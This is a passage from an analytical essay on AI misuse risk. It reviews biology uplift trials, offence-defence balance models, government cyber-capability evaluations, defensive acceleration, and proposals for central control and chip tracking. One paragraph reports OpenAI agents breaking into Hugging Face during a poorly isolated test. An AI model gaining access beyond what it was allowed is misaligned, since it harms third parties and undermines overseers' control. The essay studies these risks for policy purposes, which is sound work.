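*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

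The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

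Many people took the result as a sign that the main obstacle was *tacit knowledge*, know-how that is learned by practice and hard to write down. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation for part of the result. They read the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one task, which began with planning on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people had planned correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) had then succeeded in the laboratory. But only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%. The AI had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

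If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted bad advice may also have been better at the hands-on work. Still, the trial probably understates how much current models can help a novice.

AI helps much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did using them. About 90% of participants said safeguards gave them little trouble.

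Other results support this. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on tasks that need both biology and programming, and the best agents did as well as or better than human experts. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

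Developers of open models now also ask how much a new model adds to the ones already available. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a small group of novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either a test version of the company's new model or Kimi K3. The trial tested only planning and was too small for a statistically significant result. The comparison makes sense for a single release, because people would still have Kimi K3 if Reflection withheld Beam. But small increases in risk compound across releases. If each of ten successive models made attackers 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, the tenth would make them about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as at the start.

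The danger may not rise in proportion to the help AI gives novices. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future version of the laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

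Trained scientists may also be more important to watch than novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the five biology cases in Anthropic's September report all involved scientists. Scientists can spot bad advice and already know how to work in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, a risk that a trial testing only beginners would not detect.

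### Which limits AI removes

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society can handle misuse without stopping the spread of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. The same persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or fraud. They would therefore put the main defences outside the model, such as email filters and checks on buyers of supplies needed to make a biological weapon. They also expect AI to help defenders.

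In a 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can move faster than businesses, because they don't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. But a biological attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and tacit knowledge. They recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to their original essay, identifies biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

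AI is already making lack of skill less of an obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks alone, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which would mean that lack of practice never offered much protection. Even if expert judgement is essential, AI is getting better at supplying some of it.

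The number of skilled people shows how much this limit could matter. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. At that rate, about 1.3 million people would graduate in a decade, and if one person in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, about one of those graduates would. If AI gave the same skill to everyone on Earth, there would be about 8,000 such people.

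AI is much less help with materials and equipment. Researchers in Shanghai have built a laboratory, AutoDNA, in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) reports that people still had to build it, prepare its chemicals, restock it and help when some of the equipment failed. It also handled only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals. A lone attacker would have to own such a laboratory or use somebody else's, and an owner can check what customers want to make. How well this prevents attacks depends on those checks, and Gounder sees gaps in American DNA screening. Hackers don't face this limit, since they need only a computer and a model.

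AI could make a plot easier to keep secret. Suppose an attack needs five people, and each has a 10% chance of giving the plot away in a year. The group has a 59% chance of staying hidden for that year. If AI replaces four of them, the remaining person has a 90% chance. That person also never has to recruit anyone, which may matter more, because few people would join such a plot and anyone approached might go to the police. Using a hosted model brings back some of the risk of discovery, which the attacker can avoid by running a private copy of an open model.

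Lack of motive is the limit AI seems least likely to remove. Very few people want to kill at random on a vast scale, and many violent people have goals that a pandemic would ruin. But nobody knows how many exceptions there are, and any estimate of the risk depends heavily on that number.

Good motives also don't prevent accidents. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly, although much of the press described the models as having gone rogue. A careless hobbyist could make both mistakes, and would be less likely than OpenAI to notice.

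## Whether defence can keep up

Someone who has AI and wants to cause a catastrophe still has to get past everyone trying to prevent one. According to Premise 4, the defenders will lose because no protective measure can keep pace. Software and biology differ so much that the premise needs a separate answer for each.

### What the balance measures

The political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an invader must spend $3 million to take territory defended by a $1 million army, the balance is 3 to 1 and defence has the advantage.

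Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that definitions of this kind treat every attack as a clear success or failure, though many succeed only in part. Some versions also assume that the ratio stays the same at every level of spending, so that if $3 million just beats $1 million, $6 million must just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop both assumptions. They write *A* for what the attacker invests, *D* for what the defender invests and *F*(*A*, *D*) for the success the attacker can expect. For any chosen level of success *S*, the balance is

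*D* ÷ (the smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) = *S*)

This ratio is the inverse of the older one, so a higher number means an easier attack. Because the result depends on *D*, the balance can shift when both sides spend more, even if nobody invents a new weapon.

The function *F* is different for each kind of attack, each aim and each pair of opponents, so AI as a whole has no single balance between attack and defence. Even hacking is too broad a category to have one. A criminal who will take money from any company can pick the worst defended, but a spy who needs a particular file has to get past the defences of the ministry that holds it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, and concludes that AI would strengthen some and weaken others.

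A bigger advantage for attackers isn't always worse. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack takes many weapons. A very large advantage for attackers makes war likely but also shorter and cheaper. That last finding isn't very reassuring about pathogens, since someone who releases one isn't trying to win a quick war.

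### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example is a program with a fixed number of undiscovered flaws, *N*. An attacker and a defender both search for them. Each finds flaws at random, and the defender patches whatever it finds. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the defender will on average have patched a share *D*/*N* of the attacker's finds. The attacker can therefore expect to be left with

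*A*(1 − *D*/*N*)

usable flaws. Security researchers call these "zero-days", because the developer has had no days to fix them. The table shows the results for a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws left to an attacker who finds the same number | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
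| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | impossible |

The attacker gains when both sides go from finding one flaw to finding five, because they often find different flaws, but loses when both go from five to ten, because the defender misses fewer and fewer. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, moving them down the table, it would help attackers at first and defenders later.

Land war can follow the same pattern. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because an invader can go round it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, and Germany exploited that gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done better if both countries had had twice the resources. Growth in resources on both sides favours defence in this way only if a defender can hold any point it fully covers, and can eventually cover every point.

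A distributed world would have many attackers, which in the same model makes a defence much weaker if the defender has missed some flaws. Suppose the defender has found five of the ten. One attacker who finds two can expect one usable flaw. If ten attackers each find two independently, each unpatched flaw has an 89% chance of being found by at least one of them, so together they can expect to hold about 4.5 of the remaining five. If the defender has found all ten, extra attackers make no difference because there are no usable flaws left to find.

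Defenders would benefit if attackers searched for flaws with much the same AI as they do. Both sides would tend to find the same flaws, so defenders would already have patched many of the ones attackers found. The lack of diversity that would weaken Brin's rival AIs is an advantage here.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If developers instead add ten a month and defenders remove a tenth of the existing flaws each month, the number of flaws settles at 100, where removals equal additions. If AI lets defenders remove half the flaws each month, the number falls to 20. But if AI also leads developers to write so much more code that they add 50 flaws a month, the number returns to 100. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little or no programming skill now use AI to create software, some of which ends up inside companies. A complete defence may therefore be possible for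 a popular browser long before it is possible for software in general.

### How fast AI is getting better at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a length of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at an 80% success rate. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length models could manage at that success rate was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The length grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

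Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. They solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so the institute could no longer tell where their limit was. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so the estimates for the best models are rough. AISI also capped how much computing power each model could use, so the models are probably more capable than these results show. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which found that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

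Tests on simulated networks show the same rapid change. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed eighteen months of AI models' progress on a realistic attack on a company. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it found that the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half the attack, at about £65 an attempt. No public model finished the attack. The models struggled to manage several processes at once and were noisy enough for defenders to detect fairly easily.

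An attacker can get further by spending more on computing. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time AISI multiplied the computing a model could use by the same factor, the model got further by a roughly constant amount, and AISI saw no sign of this levelling off.

In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network that AISI also used to test open-weight models. A later version took over that network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

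AISI responded by building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

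The test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Even so, nine months earlier no public model could finish an attack on a weaker network. If open-weight models stay only months behind, people could be running a similarly capable model without any safeguards during 2027.

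Defenders can also use AI's hacking skills, so faster progress at hacking does not by itself mean that attackers are winning. In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the British government describes how nine public organisations used frontier models for a month to search their own published code for weaknesses. It reports 407 findings, some of which would have let an outsider run commands on government systems. The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 a finding, excluding the salaries of the people who checked the findings. The organisations fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one.

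AI has also helped defenders fix a flaw before attackers could use it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in July 2025. Only attackers had known about the flaw until then, and the developers patched it in time.

### From a patch to a protected computer

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. The British government's teams found that AI agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and the confirmed flaws then had to go through the ordinary repair queue.

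Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thinks this part of the work is hard to automate, for reasons Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Chismon borrows a maxim from Halvar Flake, a computer security researcher, that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal of success, because attack code either works or doesn't, and the attacker loses little when an attempt fails. A defender's AI often gets no such signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

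Slow patching matters more as attackers speed up. When a developer publishes a patch, attackers can compare the new version of the program with the old and find the flaw. If they need 20 days to turn that into an attack and a hospital needs 30 days to install the patch, the hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days, even though it patches as fast as before. To get back to 10 days of exposure, it would have to patch within 11 days. This reasoning underlies the NCSC's latest advice, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises as connecting less to the internet and patching within hours.

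Many organisations can't patch within hours. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, can go without patches for years or even decades. Some of these systems have to run without interruption. Others depend on old software whose developer has gone out of business, or need a particular old version to work with other equipment. The paper contrasts them with Chrome, which is more resilient because it gets frequent updates.

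*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) focuses on organisations that lag behind in this way. When a large technology company invests in security, customers who use its devices and services benefit too. But many of these customers also run software that they wrote or adapted themselves, and nobody else will search it for flaws. AI could therefore make the best defended organisations safer while leaving a small hospital in more danger than before.

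Besides patching, AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* recommends using AI to spot and investigate intruders and to limit the damage they do. Woodward and Rogoyski report that companies that monitor clients' networks say AI has cut the time to investigate an incident from hours to minutes. They also cite an IBM survey in which breaches cost organisations that used AI and automation heavily in their security over $2 million less on average, although such organisations may simply be better run.

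The record so far is better than premise 4 suggests. In June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about risk could go out of date within months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, and Martin reported that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Safeguards on hosted models and early access for selected defenders may have given defenders more time. Attackers may also have been slow to change their methods, or victims may not yet have noticed some break-ins. Three months without a comparable rise in attacks is too short a period to show that defence can keep up, especially since the models that solved Zero Energy are newer.

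### Biology

Attackers have a different advantage in biology, because they can choose a weapon they know the defender isn't ready for. Suppose there are 100 dangerous pathogens and the world has stockpiled vaccines against 90 of them. An informed attacker will use one of the other ten, so the stockpile may achieve very little. An attacker who can design new pathogens has even more to choose from. In the software model, by contrast, the attacker searches at random, so a defender who finds 90% of the flaws makes 90% of the attacker's finds unusable.

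Better AI for defenders may not make up for this. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein-prediction program might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A cure also takes much longer to deliver than a software patch, since people have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found the balance in biosecurity favours attackers, and *Superintelligence Strategy* reaches the same conclusion.

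However, some defences work against many pathogens at once. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean the air without anyone knowing which germ is in it. To see how much such measures could do, suppose that each infected person would normally infect three others. An outbreak dies out if that number falls below one. If clean air prevents 40% of infections, masks prevent 30% of the rest, and isolating people with symptoms prevents 30% of what remains, each person infects

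3 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.88

others, and the outbreak shrinks. These percentages are invented, but they show how several imperfect measures can add up to a sufficient one. The same measures would fail against a pathogen as contagious as measles. If each person would normally infect twelve others, they would still infect about 3.5. Isolation would also do less against a pathogen that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms, and clean air would do nothing about one that spreads through food or water.

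Early detection is useful against almost any contagious pathogen. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, and may notice an outbreak before doctors do. If cases double every four days, an outbreak found 20 days earlier is 32 times smaller. Health workers might be able to trace everyone involved in an outbreak of 50 people but not in one of 1,600.

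None of these measures requires frontier AI or depends on guessing what an attacker will do. But people have to pay for them and install them in many buildings before an attack happens. Some of the benefit of filtering an office's air goes to the workers' families rather than the owner, so the owner has too little reason to buy filters. Governments could require clean air in building codes, as they do fire safety, without controlling anyone's access to AI.

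### Missiles, drones and persuasion

In some contests, attackers gain without limit as both sides put in more effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a ship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 80% of the time, two missiles out of ten get through on average. If both sides fire ten times as many, 20 out of 100 get through, which is much worse for the ship. The ship can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors at each missile, because they would get in each other's way.

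A defender with enough drones might be able to stop a swarm of armed drones by covering all the air around a target, because defending drones can hover, coordinate with each other and destroy several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain. Even if it works for a warship, a government could hardly keep a swarm above every school and market. Cheap drones could therefore threaten civilians long after armed forces have learned to protect themselves.

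Persuasion hardly fits the definition of the balance, because measuring the balance requires agreement about who is attacking. Political campaigners usually believe they are informing the public, while their opponents may call the same message manipulation. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-written content can be as persuasive as content written by people, but people can also be exposed to a great deal of propaganda without changing their minds. AI might slowly do serious damage to public debate, but it is hard to see how one person could use persuasion alone to cause the sudden catastrophe that premise 3 describes.

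### Buterin's defensive acceleration

If the balance differs between technologies, people can try to improve it by choosing which ones to develop. Vitalik Buterin proposed this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, under the name "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants society to develop protective technologies faster without giving anyone much more power.

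Buterin divides defence into four kinds. Two are physical and protect against either large threats, for example through infrastructure that keeps working in a war, or microscopic ones, such as pathogens. The other two concern information. Cyber defence covers attacks such as password theft, where reasonable people can agree who the attacker is, while information defence covers cases where they may not, such as misleading claims. One example of information defence is Community Notes on the social network X, which shows a correction to a post only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

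Buterin prefers tools that work without a central authority, partly for political reasons. Places that are hard to invade, such as Switzerland, can have freer and more local government. In passages quoted at length in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), he adds that decentralised groups are bad at dealing with harmful behaviour. He once suggested that a scheme for funding public projects should let people pay to reduce a project's funding as well as increase it, and many people in these groups hated the idea. He compares the wider problem to mob justice. Defensive tools avoid some of this. An air filter, for example, protects people without anyone having to decide whom to punish.

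Buterin also distrusts plans to put advanced AI under one body. He ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group have it ten years before everyone else. The groups included companies, governments and international bodies, and most respondents preferred delay in all nine polls. Nielsen shares some of his distrust but notes that the results are not surprising, because Buterin's followers are largely people who want alternatives to state-run currency.

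However, Buterin doubts that a balance among many AIs would last. In his experience with Ethereum, keeping several competing groups roughly equal takes constant effort, and many markets become monopolies on their own. If AIs can improve themselves, the strongest may pull ahead quickly, and nothing would then be strong enough to restore the balance. His preferred solution in 2023 was to build AI as an extension of human thinking, eventually through devices connected to the brain, so that people would stay involved in each decision.

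Buterin's 2025 follow-up, *d/acc: one year later*, proposes stronger measures in case superhuman AI is only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build defences. He suggests making users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If that isn't enough, he wants the world to be able to cut the computing power available for AI by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need regular permission from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't use it to favour their friends. This power is much narrower than a central controller's, but it is still central. The proposal shows that even a leading supporter of decentralised defence doesn't expect it to keep up on its own if AI advances quickly.

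### Who pays, and what no defence can stop

Nielsen, a physicist and writer, admires Buterin's essay but thinks it leaves out how to make defence profitable. Safety often benefits people who haven't paid for it, so companies supply too little of it. Covid-19 vaccine makers, for example, earned almost none of the value they created. Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit, because more companies would then prepare for the next pandemic. Defensive tools that work without a central authority may therefore still need government funding.

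Nielsen also finds it hard to sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones, since most can be both. He worries most about "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be trivial to make and could threaten civilisation, but which nobody yet knows how to make. They resemble the black balls in Bostrom's urn. If no such recipes exist, Nielsen thinks defensive acceleration is very sensible. If they do, he thinks it is a good start but cannot be enough, because the only protection would be for nobody to discover them. AI that speeds up research everywhere would make their discovery harder to prevent. A central controller might slow this research, but it would have to restrict a lot of useful science without knowing which part was dangerous.

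Another objection, which also applies to ordinary threats, is that defenders have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one gap. Lohn includes this among the nine arguments for attackers. One of the nine for defenders, which can be true at the same time, is that an intruder has to get past every layer of defence, and one alarm may be enough to stop the attack.

Suppose an intruder has to pass five stages to reach a company's most valuable data, and the company catches 30% of intruders at each stage. The intruder succeeds 17% of the time, but someone who tries ten such companies has an 84% chance of getting into at least one. If better monitoring catches 60% at each stage, the intruder succeeds only 1% of the time, and the chance of getting into at least one of ten companies falls to 10%. Layers of defence therefore protect each company well, but if AI makes attempts easy enough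 for an attacker to try 1,000 companies, at least one will almost certainly be breached even at that detection rate.

The harm from a single gap in defences depends on what it exposes. If a criminal breaks into one company in a thousand, the loss is painful but limited. If that company supplies software to the other 999, or runs a region's electricity, that one break-in may be enough to cause widespread harm. Even when defenders can't prevent a break-in, they can limit the damage by separating networks and keeping backups that an intruder can't reach. There are fewer ways to limit the damage from a pathogen, because it can keep spreading after a single release.

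### The answer in each domain

Premise 4 is probably false in the long run for software whose makers can find most of the flaws and quickly update every copy. The next few years are more dangerous, because AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The premise currently looks true for hospitals, utilities and small companies with old systems, and it may stay true for many years unless someone replaces those systems or disconnects them from the internet.

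In biology, the premise is plausible as long as protection requires a separate vaccine or drug for each pathogen. Clean air and early detection could change that for many pathogens, though probably not for the worst ones an expert could design. These measures would take years to install, so for some time the balance between attack and defence will depend on how hard it is to make a pathogen. The outlook for drones is uncertain. The premise matters less for persuasion because the harm would probably be gradual.

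*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes spreading technologies widely if they favour defence, and restricting those that favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. This rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may be able both to repair a hospital's software and to help someone make a biological virus. Publishing it could improve protection against hackers while raising the risk of a pandemic. The case for restricting such a model could rest on the biological risk alone, even if defenders were certain to win in software.

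## What central control would require

Premise 5 of the case for a central controller is that one party could prevent the disasters that many separate holders of AI could not. Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument for such a party in *Leviathan* (1651). He started from the claim that people are equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by trickery or by joining with others. Without a ruler, people therefore attack out of fear as well as greed, because if they wait, someone else may strike first. Promises don't solve this, he wrote, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Hobbes wanted everyone to submit to a sovereign, either one person or an assembly, strong enough to punish anybody who broke the peace.

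Kings had no sovereign above them, but Hobbes thought this caused less misery than the same lack among individuals, because a king's arms also protected his subjects' work. AI would strengthen his argument for a sovereign if it let one person kill as many people as an army can, because every country would then have reason to worry about how its neighbours policed their citizens.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a worldwide version of the sovereign. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it could leave most decisions to others, as a liberal state does.

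A monopoly is much weaker than a singleton. A company that sold all the world's advanced AI would still have to obey the courts, and a government could break it up. A world government would be a singleton only if nothing outside it, such as an independent space colony, could challenge it. Bostrom suggests that a shared moral code could also be a singleton, if its followers treated each other so well that everyone else gained by joining.

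A central controller would need nearly as much power as a singleton, even if it made decisions only about AI. It would have to reliably overrule any state that wanted its own AI, including states with nuclear weapons.

### When one controller chooses well

A single controller can solve the problem of separate choice because it bears all the losses from weak safeguards. In the earlier example of 101 companies whose AI agents can infect one another, no company buys monitoring at $300 each, and each expects to lose $671. A single owner of all 101 would pay $30,300 for monitoring to avoid losses of about $68,000. A controller that was the only builder of AI would also have no rivals, and so no reason to cut safety to finish first.

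This works only if the controller suffers from the harm or cares about it. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm, spread evenly over the world's population. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so an American government that counted only harm to Americans would see a benefit of about $400 million and refuse to pay. A company with a monopoly might likewise ignore harm to people who aren't its customers, and a dictator who could shelter from the harm might ignore its effect on almost everyone else.

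The benefit also comes only once the controller is in place. If several parties race to become the controller, the winner gets power over all the others, so each may see a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that races are most dangerous when teams see a rival's victory this way. The prospect of central control could therefore cause the recklessness it is meant to end.

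### Who would be in charge

One candidate for the single controller is a national project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case for merging all Western work on AGI. A merger would end the race between Western companies, but also their competition to look safer and to expose each other's failings. Pooling the West's chips might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down when the work became dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, and American leaders would find it hard to pause a project they had founded to beat China. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but foreign spies would try harder to get in.

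Forethought tentatively thinks a single project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also thinks that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. One compromise would limit the central project to basic model training and safety testing, and require it to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Forethought also doubts that a merger is inevitable. For example, if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can each train one, split the revenue and both make a profit.

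A Western project would control AI only in the West unless it used its lead to stop everyone else. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would attack the project before it could do so. Satellites could find its data centres and missiles could destroy them. Building underground would take three to five times as long, giving rivals years to sabotage the work.

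An international project would give rivals a share in the technology, and so less reason to attack. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. The United States offered to give up its bombs once international controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first, and the plan failed. A leader in AI would face the same dispute over whether to share its technology before or after the others accepted inspections. Most proposals on this scale are vague about such details, so Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English.

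Governments could also take joint control to stop development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that would ban large training runs, possibly for decades, while researchers learned how to build superintelligence safely. A council initially made up of the United States and China would lead the coalition, so it would act as a single controller only while both countries agreed.

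Licensing would be less disruptive, because companies would keep building AI while a government decided which of them could and on what terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* doubts that officials could manage this, because good safety practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. It suggests making developers partly liable by default when someone uses their AI to cause great harm. A licensing agency would also need a way to find people who built AI without a licence, and it would have no authority abroad.

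Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate the rest through AI, the others sabotage its project. They might start by spying on developers and covertly spoiling training runs, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and bomb it as a last resort. If every state expects this, none should try. They also all keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. The great powers would restrain each other, but everyone else would live under something close to central control.

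For MAIM to work, states have to know what their rivals are building and roughly agree on what justifies sabotage. A data centre that trains a dangerous AI may look just like one that runs a chatbot, so *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules. If AI that could win dominance needed less computing power, states would have more and smaller projects to watch, and the standoff would be harder to maintain. The three authors don't want the standoff to last for decades and hope it will give way to slow development under joint supervision.

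### Bostrom's two remedies

These arrangements mostly control the builders of AI. Bostrom (2019) considers what societies would need if a technology of mass destruction were already easy for anyone to use. One requirement is *preventive policing*, a state's ability to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from committing a highly illegal act. Punishment isn't enough, because some people don't care whether they get caught. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation.

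He illustrates preventive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record constantly. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, who can then question the wearer or send the police or a drone. If the price fell to about $140 a year per person, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of the world's economic output.

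The other requirement is global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate when the stakes are highest. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps to protect their privacy, would endanger all the others. Such surveillance would take years to build, but instructions for a new weapon could spread in days, so Bostrom raises the possibility of building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He warns that this too could make oppression more likely, and he doesn't say whether the protection would be worth that risk.

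Monitoring chips instead of people would be much less intrusive, but it would be enough only while dangerous AI needed a lot of chips.

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) looks at how inspectors could enforce an international limit on AI training. Newly made chips are the easiest to control, because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could shut the factory down. Factories for such chips are currently too big and complex to hide.

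Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Investigators who know the owner may still not know where the chips are. Epoch has found the buildings for only 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites.

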